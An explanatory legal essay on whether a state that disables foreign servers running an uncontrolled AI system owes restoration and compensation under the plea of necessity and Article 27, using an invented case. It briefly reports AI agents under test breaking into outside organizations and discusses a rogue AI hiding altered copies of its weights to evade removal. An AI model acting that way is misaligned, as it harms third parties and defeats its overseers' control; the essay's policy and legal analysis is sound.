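# Compensation and restoration after an emergency takedown of foreign AI servers

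## The takedown, the plea of necessity and Article 27

In a takedown, a state stops servers abroad from working by cutting them off, erasing them, seizing them or destroying them. A government might consider one if an AI system that nobody controlled were running in a foreign data center and threatening serious harm, and the host government could not or would not act in time. Without the host government's consent, a takedown would normally breach international law, but the state that carries it out (the acting state) may have a defence called the plea of necessity. If the defence succeeds, the takedown is not wrongful. It will still have left a data center full of ruined or idle machines, which companies and public bodies with no part in the emergency relied on. The acting state's legal advisers then have to work out when the state must restore what it interrupted, and whether it must pay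 for what was lost.

The main text on both points is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), usually known as the Articles on State Responsibility. The Commission is a United Nations body of lawyers that writes down and develops general international law. It did not have AI in mind when it drafted the Articles, and no international rule written for AI seems to deal with takedowns. A legal adviser therefore works from general rules and analogies with ships, dams and fisheries.

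Events in 2026 made the subject less hypothetical. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 700 agents had joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organizations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). These cases involved agents under test, not an AI system that has established itself in a foreign data center and resists removal.

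Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the American research organization RAND, examined three options governments might use against that more extreme case. They were electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space, a global internet shutdown, and specialized AI tools that would hunt the rogue system. He thought none of them likely to be reliable. He deliberately left out more local measures, such as cutting the power to data centers, but said the excluded options were likely critical parts of an overall strategy. Taking down a single data center is one of those local measures, and it is much easier to imagine a government ordering that than any of the three global options.

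### What a takedown does to the servers

If the acting state cuts a network link, the machines keep their data and may keep running, but customers cannot reach them. The loss is downtime, which largely stops growing once the link is restored. It can spread widely if other traffic depends on the same equipment. Schaller's *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures* (2017) gives the example of a state that responds to a malicious cyber operation by shutting down foreign infrastructure that a larger region relies on for communication. Even if that response is lawful toward one state, it may breach obligations toward others.

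Erasing storage destroys the data but leaves the hardware usable. The operator, the company or public body that runs the data center, may lose little, since it can reinstall its own systems. A cloud customer (a person, firm or public body whose data or services run on the operator's machines) can lose far more if it kept no copy elsewhere, because spare hardware would not restore its data.

Seizure takes both machines and data from the operator, but the acting state can return them. Until it does, the operator cannot use equipment that ages quickly, and a foreign government holds the customers' files. If the state destroys the servers, the operator loses the hardware, customers lose any data they had not copied, and the service stays down until the hardware is replaced.

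These differences matter legally. An acting state can fulfil a duty to return to compliance by reconnecting a link or returning a seized machine. If it has wrecked a server, compensation is almost the only remedy left, and that is where the law is least settled.

### An invented case

State A disables a data center in state B because an uncontrolled AI system is running there. B is the host state, the state on whose territory the servers stand. The facts are these:

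- The data center has 2,000 servers.
- The takedown ruins 500 of them, worth $200,000 each.
- It keeps the other 1,500 offline for 30 days.
- The danger had ended after day 20.
- The customers include firms in B and a public health agency of state C.

C is a third state, meaning any state other than A and B that suffers loss, directly or through its nationals. It did not host the servers or decide to take them down. The ruined hardware comes to $100 million, not counting data or downtime. For the last ten days, A kept 1,500 working servers offline when no danger remained to justify it.

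### From obligation to defence

The legal analysis starts with an obligation that A owes to B. The Articles on State Responsibility do not supply one, because the International Law Commission left the content of states' obligations to other rules and dealt only with what follows from a breach. The obvious candidate is the duty to respect B's territorial sovereignty. A breaches this duty if the takedown violates B's sovereignty and is attributable to A. Attribution is easy to show when A's own military or police carry out the takedown. A breach ordinarily makes A responsible, and A must then stop the wrongful conduct if it is continuing and make full reparation through restitution, compensation and satisfaction (such as an apology) as needed to undo the injury.

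A's lawyers will look for what the Articles call a circumstance precluding wrongfulness, a reason why conduct that does not conform to an obligation is nevertheless not wrongful. Most of these circumstances fit the facts badly. Consent applies only if B gave it. Self-defence and countermeasures depend on something the other state did first, and on these facts B has done nothing wrong. Force majeure covers involuntary conduct, whereas A acted on purpose. Distress covers an official saving his or her own life or the lives of people in that official's care. That leaves necessity, which does not require B to be at fault.

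A also does not have to show which state, if any, was behind the AI system. This could matter a lot in practice, because a government that had to settle that question before acting might act too late. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Working out who was responsible emerged as a key need.

The price of this freedom is a set of strict conditions. Under Article 25, A can plead necessity only if:

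- the takedown was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril;
- it did not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which A owed the obligation, or of the international community as a whole;
- the obligation in question does not itself rule out the plea;
- A did not contribute to the situation.

All four must hold, and A is not the sole judge of whether they do. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) stated both rules in the *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* case of 1997, when it rejected Hungary's plea of necessity for abandoning work on a system of dams on the Danube.

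The "only way" requirement is probably the hardest for an AI takedown to meet. The International Law Commission explained in its commentary that the plea fails if another lawful course was open, even a costlier or less convenient one, and that cooperation with other states counts as one. If a call to B's government or to the operator would have got the servers switched off in time, A has no defence. Necessity also does not cover anything beyond what the purpose strictly required, so if cutting the network link would have contained the AI system, A cannot justify ruining 500 machines.

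The peril must also be objectively established, and a fear that something might happen is not enough. The Commission accepted that experts will often disagree about a danger that has not yet materialized, and that some uncertainty about the future does not defeat the plea if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril. A would therefore need evidence about this system on these machines. General arguments that advanced AI is dangerous would not be enough, however good they were. The ICJ did allow that a distant peril can count as imminent, but only if it is already certain and inevitable that it will occur, and few claims about AI systems could meet that standard.

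If losing its public health agency's servers for 30 days seriously impaired C's ability to protect its population, the plea may fail toward C under the second condition, even if it succeeds toward B. This assumes that A owed C an obligation, which is not obvious when the servers are in B.

Whether A contributed to the situation may depend on where the AI system came from. The Commission wrote that the contribution must be substantial, and not merely incidental or peripheral. If a laboratory belonging to A's government built the system and lost control of it, A would have serious difficulty pleading necessity. It is much harder to say whether A contributed if the system came from a private company working in A under light regulation, and no court seems to have decided a similar case.

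The Commission also did not intend Article 25 to cover conduct that the rules on the use of force already regulate. Article 26 adds that no defence of this kind excuses the breach of a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states cannot set it aside by agreement. The prohibition of aggression is one such norm. A state that bombs a data center will therefore need another justification, most likely self-defence. The invented case assumes that A's takedown did not amount to a use of force, but B could contest that because 500 machines were wrecked.

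### The two limbs of Article 27

Suppose A satisfies all of this. Article 27 then provides that relying on the defence is "without prejudice to" two matters:

- Under paragraph (a), the duty to comply with the obligation that the state had set aside, "if and to the extent that the circumstance precluding wrongfulness no longer exists".
- Under paragraph (b), "the question of compensation for any material loss caused by the act in question".

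Lawyers call this a without-prejudice clause, meaning that it leaves a question open and creates no duty either way. The International Law Commission used this form for paragraph (a) because the facts behind the emergency might also end the obligation itself, as when a serious breach entitles the other party to terminate a treaty. The Commission used it for paragraph (b) because it did not think it possible to specify in general terms when compensation is payable.

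Paragraph (a) reflects the fact that necessity never removes the obligation, but only stops the breach from being wrongful while the emergency lasts. Afterwards the obligation applies in full again, and the return to it is called the resumption of compliance. The idea is much older than the Articles. In 1837 British forces entered American territory and destroyed the *Caroline*, a privately owned vessel that was supplying rebels in Canada. When the two governments closed the matter in 1842, Lord Ashburton, the British envoy, accepted that such a necessity could suspend respect for another state's territory only "for the shortest possible period". In the invented case, A loses its excuse after day 20, so it has no excuse for keeping B's data center offline for the last ten days.

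Paragraph (b) concerns loss for which A has an excuse, such as the 500 servers (if ruining them really was necessary) and the first 20 days of downtime. The Commission distinguished this from the compensation that a wrongdoer owes. It described an adjustment of losses between the state that relies on the defence and "any State directly affected", and it used the term "material loss" because it is narrower than "damage" elsewhere in the Articles. That description covers only states, not the operator and its customers, who bear most of the actual loss here.

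The Commission also explained that it included the paragraph because, without the possibility of compensation, a state could defend its own interests and shift the cost onto an innocent state. It left the possibility and extent of payment to agreement between the states concerned rather than setting a rule. Whether A must pay B anything without such an agreement is disputed.

### How firm this law is

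The Articles on State Responsibility are not a treaty. In December 2001 the UN General Assembly took note of them and commended them to governments but did not decide whether they should become a convention, a question it has regularly revisited. The United Nations' *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts*, a summary of the latest discussions in October and November 2025, records that several delegations wanted to negotiate a convention, while others feared that negotiating one would unsettle rules that states already accept. The Assembly adopted a further resolution on 15 December 2025, listed as 80/159 in the United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal)*, and is due to consider the question again in 2028.

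States are bound by customary international law, which grows out of what they do in the belief that the law requires it. Many of the Articles record such custom, and courts often use them. The United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2012) reproduces a compilation of 154 instances, up to January 2010, in which international courts, tribunals and other bodies had referred to the Articles or their commentaries. Not every article has the same standing. In *Statement at the 80th General Assembly Sixth Committee*, Thornton (2025), speaking for the United States, said that certain articles go beyond existing custom, though she acknowledged that states rely on many of them as an authoritative guide. She did not say which articles go beyond custom.

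The Article 25 conditions that would apply to a takedown are fairly well established. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* the ICJ considered the conditions relevant to the case and held that they reflect customary international law. It also stated that the duty to comply revives as soon as the necessity ends, which supports Article 27(a). On compensation, the court only noted that Hungary had accepted a duty to compensate its partner, and one party's concession is much weaker support than a holding.

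CCDCOE's *Plea of necessity*, a page kept by a NATO-accredited cyber defence center in Estonia, collects statements from eight governments on how they think necessity applies to cyber operations: the Czech Republic, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. All eight accept that the plea, or something close to it, can be available in principle. In Norway's example, which is the closest to the invented case, someone is using infrastructure in a third country for a wrongful cyber operation. Norway accepts that the injured state may, under certain conditions, disrupt that operation even though this violates the third country's sovereignty.

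The Dutch statement gives the most detail about the danger required for the plea. The Netherlands considers the electricity grid, the water supply and the banking system essential interests. The harm need not be physical or have happened yet, but it must be imminent, objectively verifiable and more than an inconvenience. Germany similarly accepts that large-scale functional impairment can amount to a grave peril. France says its measures would remain peaceful, and Sweden expects the plea to be available only rarely.

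These statements are evidence of what eight governments believe the law to be, and they do not bind anyone else. The governments had hostile cyber operations in mind, so applying the statements to an AI system acting on its own takes a further step, though not a large one, since the plea doesn't depend on who or what caused the peril. None of the eight passages mentions compensation.

No state appears to have publicly pleaded necessity to justify disabling servers abroad. *The plea of necessity* (Arimatsu and Schmitt, 2021) described the plea as an often overlooked response to hostile cyber operations, and that still seems fair. The closest precedents involve ships. In 1967 Britain bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker that had run aground outside British waters and was spilling oil toward the Cornish coast. Britain stressed the extreme danger and the failure of everything else it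 had tried, but offered no legal justification, and nobody protested. In 1995 Canada seized a Spanish trawler, the *Estai*, on the high seas and called the arrest necessary to stop overfishing. Spain took the case to the ICJ, which found that it had no jurisdiction. By then Canada had agreed with the European Community to release the ship, with both sides reserving their legal positions. Unlike a foreign data center, neither ship was on another state's territory.

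Japan may provide the first real test of the plea of necessity. Its parliament passed a law on "active cyber defense" on 16 May 2025, as Science Japan reported. Starting in 2027, the police and the Self-Defense Forces will be able to disable foreign servers that they identify as staging grounds for cyberattacks, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Japan's New Cybersecurity Law Signals More Offensive Posture*. The law gives Japanese officers domestic authority, but it is no defence against a claim by the host state. If a host state protests, Japan will need a justification in international law. It has already said that it regards necessity as available when the conditions of Article 25 are met.

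## Ending the measures and returning to compliance

In the invented case, A's defence ends after day 20, when 1,500 working servers are still offline. Article 27(a) doesn't specify which obligation A must then comply with or how to bring a data center back online. A's lawyers have to work out which obligations have revived, from what date, and what A must physically do to comply with each one.

They can start by listing the obligations that the takedown set aside, with respect for B's sovereignty at the top. Treaties may add more, for example if A had promised to go through B's police before touching evidence there, or if a telecommunications treaty protects the link that A cut. Anything A owes to C belongs on a separate list, since the plea may succeed toward B but fail toward C.

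A's lawyers then need to check that each obligation is still in force. The International Law Commission left this question to other rules, chiefly the law of treaties. B cannot rely on the revival of treaty duties that the ICJ described in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* if the treaty expired in the meantime. The duty to respect sovereignty is less easily ended because it belongs to general international law, and the Commission wrote that a breach of such an obligation never ends it by itself.

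A also needs a list of the measures it took. A single takedown may combine a filter on a network link, seals on a server room, a hidden administrator account and the seizure of drives. Necessity covers only what is strictly required, so each measure needs its own justification for as long as it lasts, and A may have to lift some well before others.

### Resuming performance and paying for the interval

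Paddeu, in *Investment Tribunals, the Duty of Compensation in Cases of Necessity*, uses an example to separate two duties that are easily confused. One state owes another ten tonnes of rice on the first day of every month. A situation of necessity lasts from 10 February to 15 July 2020, and the state misses five deliveries, from March to July. The necessity defence excuses all five. The ordinary duty applies again on 1 August, and if the state fails to deliver ten tonnes then, it is responsible from that date.

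Whether the state must pay for the rice it did not deliver is a separate question. Its original duty was to deliver rice, with no option to pay instead. A duty to make good the five missed deliveries would be a new obligation, and whoever claims it has to find a rule that creates it. Paddeu makes this argument against the *EDF v. Argentina* rulings, which inferred a duty to compensate from the fact that the plea is temporary.

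In the takedown, the first 20 days of downtime correspond to the missed deliveries. Reconnecting the servers on day 21 does not settle that loss or amount to an admission that A owes anything for it. A also cannot keep the servers offline longer by offering to pay for the first 20 days.

The analogy is imperfect because A is in a worse position than the state in the example. That state owed rice once a month, so it had about two weeks after the emergency before it had to do anything. A has no such gap because it must respect sovereignty at all times, so the exact date on which the danger ended matters much more.

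### Dating the end of the danger

The clearest attempt to put dates on a state of necessity is *LG&E v. Argentina*, decided in 2006 by a tribunal at ICSID, the World Bank's center for disputes between states and foreign investors. Argentina had promised investors in its gas sector that it would calculate tariffs in US dollars and adjust them to an American price index. It dropped both promises during its economic collapse. The tribunal found that a state of necessity existed from 1 December 2001, when the government issued an emergency decree in the face of a possible bank run, until 26 April 2003, when, in the tribunal's account, President Kirchner was elected. Argentina's obligations resumed the next day, and it was liable from then on because it had neither restored the tariffs nor compensated the investors. The tribunal kept the same dates in its 2007 award on damages.

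The precision of these dates is a little misleading. The tribunal's test was whether the country had recovered a certain degree of stability, and an election is a rough proxy for that. The date doesn't match the event either, because the first round of voting took place on 27 April and Kirchner became president-elect only in May, after his opponent withdrew. In a footnote to the text introduced by Reinisch (2007) in *International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID)*, the tribunal also called it fair for Argentina to suspend its guarantees until the government could manage to resume them, which is a looser standard than the end of the crisis. The tribunal relied mainly on an emergency clause in the investment treaty and used Article 25 only as support, so the decision illustrates how to date a necessity period but doesn't set a rule for doing it.

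A more careful example is the France-New Zealand Arbitration Tribunal's *Rainbow Warrior (New Zealand v. France)* (1990). After French agents sank a Greenpeace ship in Auckland, France agreed that two of them, Major Mafart and Captain Prieur, would spend three years on the Pacific island of Hao and would not leave without New Zealand's consent. In December 1987 France flew Mafart to Paris for medical treatment without that consent. He left hospital on 6 January 1988. French military doctors then declared him unfit to serve overseas, but New Zealand's doctor reported on 12 February that he could go back. The tribunal accepted the evacuation but held that France should have returned him from 12 February. The defence was distress rather than necessity, but Article 27(a) applies to both, and the International Law Commission cited the award in support of it.

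Article 27 leaves open whether the defence ends when the danger ends or when the acting state could reasonably have known that it had ended, and these rulings point to different answers. The LG&E tribunal fixed a date in hindsight. The Rainbow Warrior tribunal chose the date of a medical report, more than a month after Mafart had left hospital. If the AI system disappeared on day 20 but a competent inspection could not have confirmed this before the end of day 23, A has ten unexcused days under the first approach and seven under the second.

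The words "no longer exists" in Article 27(a) support the stricter approach. But the Commission judged the start of a peril by the evidence reasonably available at the time, and it would be odd to judge its end by a different standard. The second approach seems better, provided that A kept inspecting the machines, because a state that stops inspecting them on day 15 should not benefit from its resulting ignorance.

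### Releasing servers in stages

The duty to comply returns "if and to the extent" that the justification no longer exists. The International Law Commission explained that these words cover cases where conditions ease gradually, allowing a state to perform part of its obligation before the rest. This could happen at a data center, where inspectors can clear some machines sooner than others.

Suppose inspectors clear 1,200 of the 1,500 servers by the end of day 10 and need until day 20 for the other 300. A then has no excuse for keeping the 1,200 offline after day 10. If it keeps everything offline until day 30 anyway, the unexcused downtime is 1,200 servers for 20 days plus 300 servers for ten, or 27,000 server-days. If A had needed to keep all 1,500 offline until day 20, the total would be 15,000. The danger ends completely on day 20 in both cases, but A's exposure is nearly twice as large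 in the first because it should have released the 1,200 cleared servers without waiting for the rest.

A may have a good reason not to split the servers up. Clean machines often share storage, network equipment or management software with suspect ones, and reconnecting them could give the AI system a way back. A would have to show that this was true of these machines and that separating them was impractical.

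Releasing most of the servers does not excuse keeping the rest. Paddeu notes that the Commission elsewhere treated partial compliance as a breach, although the idea of partial resumption might suggest partial exoneration. If A reconnects 1,400 servers on day 21 and holds 100 for no good reason, it is still in breach over the 100.

How quickly A must act is less clear. The LG&E tribunal allowed no interval. The Commission was more flexible and accepted that states may need to settle the practical arrangements for resuming performance. Restarting 1,500 servers safely takes time, so a few days spent following a restart plan agreed with B and the operator look defensible, but ten days without a plan do not.

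### Ceasing, repairing and making restitution

"Restoration" can mean at least three things. Ceasing the measure means A ends whatever still keeps the servers from working, by reconnecting the link, removing the seals, returning seized machines and deleting its access tools. Repair means fixing or replacing what the takedown damaged, such as a burnt-out server or a lost database. Restitution is a wrongdoer's duty to re-establish the situation that existed before the wrongful act.

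Article 27(a) covers ceasing the measure but not repair. The International Law Commission stated that compliance in this provision includes cessation of the wrongful conduct. The Commission recognized that a state may sometimes have to restore the previous situation after completing a lawful activity, but treated that as a matter for a separate obligation outside the Articles. B would therefore need a treaty or another rule requiring A to repair the servers, and A would become responsible only if it failed to do so. No general rule of this kind seems to exist for takedowns.

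Restitution requires a wrongful act, so A owes none for what it did while the plea applied, but it may owe some for what it did afterwards.

| What A did | What A must do when the danger ends | What Article 27(a) leaves unrepaired |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the network link | Reconnect it and remove any filters | Business lost during the excused downtime |
| Erased storage | Let the operator reinstall its systems | The erased data |
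| Seized machines | Return the machines and drives | Lost use during the excused period, and any damage |
| Destroyed servers | Withdraw its people and access tools | The hardware, and data with no other copy |

Cessation and restitution can look identical, as in the Commission's example of returning seized objects. The distinction still matters because a state can refuse restitution when the burden would be out of all proportion to the benefit of getting restitution instead of compensation. Cessation has no such limit, so if A still holds 50 of B's old servers after day 20, it cannot keep them on the ground that shipping costs more than they are worth.

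For the same reason, A cannot pay compensation and keep its measures in place. Under Article 29, a state that makes full reparation must still perform the obligation it breached. The LG&E tribunal, however, said that Argentina should have restored the tariffs or at least compensated the investors. That alternative makes sense for a gas company that lost money, but it is harder to apply to a government that wants a foreign agency out of a data center on its territory. World Trade Organization rules may offer a better model, because they allow compensation only if a state cannot practicably withdraw the measure at once, and only until it does. They apply here only by analogy, but they would suit a case where a server takes weeks to restore safely.

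Access tools are probably the easiest item to overlook. If A entered the data center remotely, it may have left behind an account or software that would let it return. Governments may disagree about whether the mere presence of such a tool breaches B's sovereignty, but after day 20 A can no longer use the emergency to defend it. If A has acted wrongfully, B can also ask for assurances and guarantees against repetition where the circumstances require them. The Commission described assurances as normally verbal and guarantees as involving something more, such as preventive measures. B will want enough technical detail for the operator to check that the tools are gone, and A may resist providing it if it uses the same tools elsewhere.

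### Recording the handover

No rule prescribes a form for the handover, but A and B will both need a record of it, because the date on which each measure ended determines which losses have an excuse. It should include at least:

- the time at which A lifted each measure;
- the serial number and condition of each machine returned;
- the access tools removed, and who checked;
- the copies of data that A still holds, and why;
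- any machine or backup still under restriction, with a date for reviewing it;
- the points on which A and B disagree.

Both governments can sign this without conceding any legal point. Canada and the European Community did so when they settled the *Estai* dispute, and Canada undertook to repeal the regulations that applied its fisheries law to Spanish and Portuguese vessels in the area. A should similarly withdraw any domestic order that still authorizes its officers to block or enter B's data center.

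A needs forensic copies of the servers to prove that its plea was justified, but those copies also contain customers' files, including the health agency's. Once the danger is over, A has no obvious excuse for keeping files unrelated to the AI system. One solution would be to leave a sealed copy with a neutral custodian and let each side examine it under agreed conditions.

### Proving that the system is gone

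The legal question is whether the peril that justified holding these particular machines still exists. A does not have to prove that no copy of the AI system exists anywhere in the world, and it could not do so.

Inspectors would first look for a running system. They can keep the servers on an isolated network, compare the installed software with clean versions, and search for accounts or scheduled tasks that could start the system again. They then have to search the storage for the AI model's files, the largest of which normally hold its weights, the numbers set during training. If a backup made during the emergency includes those files, an operator following its normal recovery procedure could restore the system.

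Searching for a file's digital fingerprint finds exact copies but can miss copies that someone, or the AI system itself, has compressed, encrypted or altered. Customers may also have encrypted their backups with keys that neither A nor the operator holds. If the health agency has done this, A and B would need its cooperation to check its files.

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute surveyed what governments would need for a coordinated halt to dangerous AI work. They saw no technological obstacle to periodic inspections of data centers or to continuous monitoring by inspectors or tamper-resistant cameras. They rated software monitoring as much less ready and thought it might be easier to subvert. These ratings are preliminary and cover monitoring of AI hardware and its use, not a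 search for one hidden copy.

Barnett and colleagues were more pessimistic about copies, warning that it becomes very hard to prevent the use of powerful model weights once malicious actors or the public have them. They also wanted any halt to be reversible "once safety is assured". There seems to be no accepted test for this, so A and B would have to agree on one, which might require a fixed period of running in isolation without signs of the system, new credentials for every account, and a scan or quarantine of every backup.

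A copy in another country would not normally justify keeping B's clean servers offline. The takedown has to be the only way to meet the peril, and keeping machines in B idle does nothing about a copy elsewhere. A dormant copy in B's own backups is harder to dismiss because it could become dangerous if someone restored it. But locking away the backup would usually prevent that with much less disruption than keeping the whole data center offline. A might therefore be able to justify restricting some backups long after it has to release the servers.

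### When A and B disagree

Neither A nor B is the sole judge of whether A's defence still applies. Unless they have accepted the jurisdiction of a court or tribunal, each government acts on its own assessment and takes the risk of being wrong. Since A relies on the defence, A should presumably have to show that the danger continues. However, a tribunal might not put the whole burden on A. In LG&E, the tribunal ruled against the investors on whether Argentina had contributed to its own crisis because they had not proved that it had.

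In the dispute over Mafart's health, France argued that only its military doctors were competent to decide whether he was fit, and that their opinion was conclusive. The France-New Zealand Arbitration Tribunal did not defer to them. A's cyber agency would have a weaker case for the same claim, because Mafart was a French officer, whereas the servers do not belong to A.

Access to the evidence narrowed that dispute. France had refused to let a New Zealand military aircraft bring a doctor to Hao, but New Zealand's doctor examined Mafart on the day he reached Paris and several times afterwards. According to the summary in *Rainbow Warrior Case*, New Zealand's doctors agreed that nobody could have examined him satisfactorily on Hao, though they denied that the evacuation was an emergency. The governments also agreed to send a third party, the Dutch official Adriaan Bos, to Hao to report on how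 Prieur was serving there. A and B could let B's engineers inspect the servers alongside A's, and appoint a neutral expert for any machines they still disagree about.

B may reconnect the servers without A's permission if its operator is able to. A would need a new plea of necessity to take them down again, and it could not rely on the old emergency if that had ended. A's case would be stronger if B had ignored clear evidence that the system was still there.

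### Days 21 to 30

A may offer several reasons for keeping the measures in place during the last ten days. If it could not have known before day 23 that the system was gone, it has a fair argument for the first three of those days. It may also be allowed some time for a prompt restart. Concern that the backups contain copies of the system would justify isolating the backups but little else.

A also cannot invoke necessity to keep the servers offline until B promises not to claim compensation, because that promise has nothing to do with the peril.

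A also cannot extend the defence just by finding another reason for the same measure. France took Prieur to Paris in May 1988 because her father was dying. He died on 16 May, but France kept her there because she was pregnant and later because she had a baby. The tribunal found France in breach both for removing her and for failing to return her. If A first held the servers because of an active AI system and now wants to hold them for a criminal investigation, it needs B's consent or some other legal basis for the investigation.

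For the rest of the ten days, A is committing a continuing wrongful act and owes full reparation for the overrun. Subject to strict conditions, B could also consider countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps meant to make A comply.

### When nothing is left to resume

None of this helps B with the 500 ruined servers. Canada could hand back the *Estai*, but Britain had no tanker to return after it bombed the *Torrey Canyon*. A must still respect B's sovereignty in the future and withdraw any people or tools that remain in the data center. After that, A has nothing left to stop, because the act that ruined the servers is over even though the loss continues.

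An obligation can expire even if its object still exists. By the time the Rainbow Warrior tribunal ruled, the three-year term on Hao had expired. New Zealand argued that time spent off the island should not count and asked for both agents to be returned. The tribunal refused because France no longer had a duty to keep them there. Similarly, if A had stopped sharing data under an agreement with B that expired on day 25, A would have no duty under that agreement to resume sharing on day 30. It would still be responsible for the unexcused days before the agreement ended.

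Awkwardly, a state that seizes servers must return them under Article 27(a), but it has nothing to return if it destroys them. The main legal check on destruction is therefore the requirement of strict necessity. If A meets that requirement, B can rely only on Article 27(b).

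## Whether a lawful takedown must be paid for

If the plea of necessity succeeds, Article 27(b) is the only part of the Articles on State Responsibility that deals with B's losses from the takedown while the danger lasted. In the invented case, those losses are the 500 ruined servers and the first 20 days of downtime on the others, which comes to 30,000 server-days of downtime. A will argue that it owes nothing because it broke no rule, and B will argue that A should pay because it protected itself at B's expense. A probably has the better legal position, because B is claiming the money and has to find a rule that requires A to pay. But the case for such a rule isn't hopeless, and many of the lawyers who doubt that it exists still think payment would be fair.

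### What the drafters left open

Under Article 36 of the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a state responsible for a wrongful act "is under an obligation to compensate" for the damage. Article 27(b) refers only to "the question of compensation for any material loss".

The International Law Commission was more sympathetic to payment than this wording suggests. According to Paddeu, two of its Special Rapporteurs on state responsibility, Roberto Ago and James Crawford, supported a duty to compensate, as did several other members when the Commission debated an earlier version in 1980. None of them wanted to commit to a precise rule, because there was little practice to draw on and the possible cases varied widely. When the Commission returned to the text before 2001, members mostly discussed whether to extend the clause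 to every defence, and nobody specifically endorsed a duty to pay in cases of necessity.

The commentary does contain one phrase that helps B. It describes compensation, in certain situations, as "a proper condition" for allowing a state to rely on a defence. It does not identify those situations, and its only example is Hungary's acceptance of the principle in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*.

B could take the phrase literally and argue that payment is a condition of the necessity plea. If A refused to pay, the plea would fail, the takedown would be wrongful, and A would owe full reparation for the ruined servers. This is hard to reconcile with Article 25, which lists the conditions of necessity and does not mention payment. B could argue more modestly that the takedown stays lawful but A has a separate duty to cover the material loss. That fits the text better, but B would need a source for that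 duty, and the commentary does not provide one.

Some of this disagreement comes from an older one about whether necessity is a justification or an excuse. If it is a justification, A acted lawfully, and people who act lawfully do not usually pay for the losses they cause. If it is only an excuse, A acted wrongfully and escapes some of the consequences, but would still have to pay for material loss. The phrase "precluding wrongfulness" suggests a justification, and Paddeu reports that most states that support the defence see it that way.

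The Commission's discussions were less consistent. In a 1999 debate recorded in the United Nations' *Summary records of the meetings of the fifty-first meeting*, one speaker described necessity as a temporary excuse for non-performance and thought that the underlying obligation "still had some weight". B would find it easier to claim payment on that view, but would have to explain why A escapes a wrongdoer's other duties and not this one. Paddeu thinks it is hard to find a principle that explains the difference.

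### When A and B cannot agree

The commentary leaves payment to agreement, so B might argue that A must at least negotiate. But the commentary is not binding, and even a duty to negotiate would not oblige A to accept the amount B proposes. If the talks fail, Article 27(b) provides neither a default amount nor a court to set one.

B can take A to the ICJ or an arbitral tribunal only if A has consented to its jurisdiction. Even then, B would have to show that a treaty, custom or a general principle of law requires payment for lawful conduct.

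International law sometimes requires a state to pay for a lawful act. Under the rules on expropriation, a government may lawfully take foreign property for a public purpose but must pay for it. For a takedown, the simplest source of such a duty would be a treaty between A and B. In *BG Group v. Argentina* (2007), an investment tribunal thought that the investment treaty between Britain and Argentina could itself require payment for emergency measures. Without a treaty, B has to rely on custom or a general principle, and most of the argument has been about custom.

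### What investment tribunals have decided

Most of the modern rulings come from arbitrations between governments and foreign investors. Argentina, Bolivia, Egypt and Zimbabwe have all pleaded necessity in these cases, and the investors argued that they were owed compensation even if the plea succeeded.

These rulings are imperfect guides to a takedown. They concern how a government treated investors on its own territory, and a treaty gave those investors the right to sue. The tribunals also usually rejected the plea for other reasons, so most of their remarks about payment did not affect the result.

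The tribunal in *CMS v. Argentina* (2005) came closest to simply asserting a duty to compensate. It rejected Argentina's plea of necessity but said that Article 27 established the appropriate rule and that a state relying on the plea would owe compensation. It cited four older cases and appealed to the principles governing most domestic legal systems, but gave no references for those principles.

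An annulment committee reviewed the award in 2007. These committees can set aside an ICSID award for a few serious defects, but they can't correct ordinary legal errors. The committee rejected the tribunal's reading of Article 27(b). It described the provision as a without-prejudice clause, not a stipulation, and noted that the Articles do not specify when compensation might be due. Its interpretation carries some extra weight because one of its three members, Crawford, had led the final drafting of the Articles.

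The committee severely criticized the tribunal's reasoning on necessity, but it appears to have annulled only a separate finding about a treaty clause on honouring commitments to investors. Argentina still had to pay the damages. Paddeu writes that the committee annulled the award partly because of this mistake, which seems to overstate the decision. The decision shows that Article 27(b) does not create a duty to pay, but the committee did not settle whether some other rule does.

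In *Enron v. Argentina* and *Sempra v. Argentina*, both from 2007, the tribunals accepted that the parties should settle the question of payment themselves and added that, if they did not, the tribunal hearing the dispute would decide it. But a tribunal with that power still needs a rule under which to order A to pay. Neither tribunal identified one, and neither needed to, because both rejected the plea. A tribunal could do without a rule if A and B expressly asked it to decide on grounds of fairness (*ex aequo et bono*). States rarely agree to that, though A might prefer it to a long argument about whether its plea was valid.

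The *EDF v. Argentina* tribunal (2012) held that, to plead necessity, Argentina had to prove as one of the key elements that it had returned to the earlier situation when possible or compensated the investor. The plea failed on this element and also because Argentina had contributed to its own crisis. Argentina complained that the tribunal had invented the requirement, but in 2016 an annulment committee called it inherent in the concept of necessity, since necessity can justify a departure from an obligation only while the necessity lasts.

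The rice deliveries already showed the weakness in this reasoning. It is even less convincing for the 500 ruined servers, because A has nothing to resume and so payment can't substitute for resuming late. Still, A's advisers shouldn't ignore the ruling, because a tribunal that followed it could reject A's entire defence if A refused to pay.

The LG&E tribunal denied the duty to compensate and awarded the investors nothing for the period in which it accepted Argentina's plea of necessity. It reasoned that necessity excluded the wrongfulness of Argentina's measures and therefore exempted Argentina from liability. Paddeu calls this circular, since the dispute is about whether a state may have to pay even though its act was not wrongful.

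Lawyers disagree about what this ruling decided. Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Compensation*, lists it among the decisions that accepted the defence but left open whether some payment remained due. He is a member of the International Law Commission, so his reading deserves attention, but Paddeu's seems better because the tribunal excluded the necessity period from its damages.

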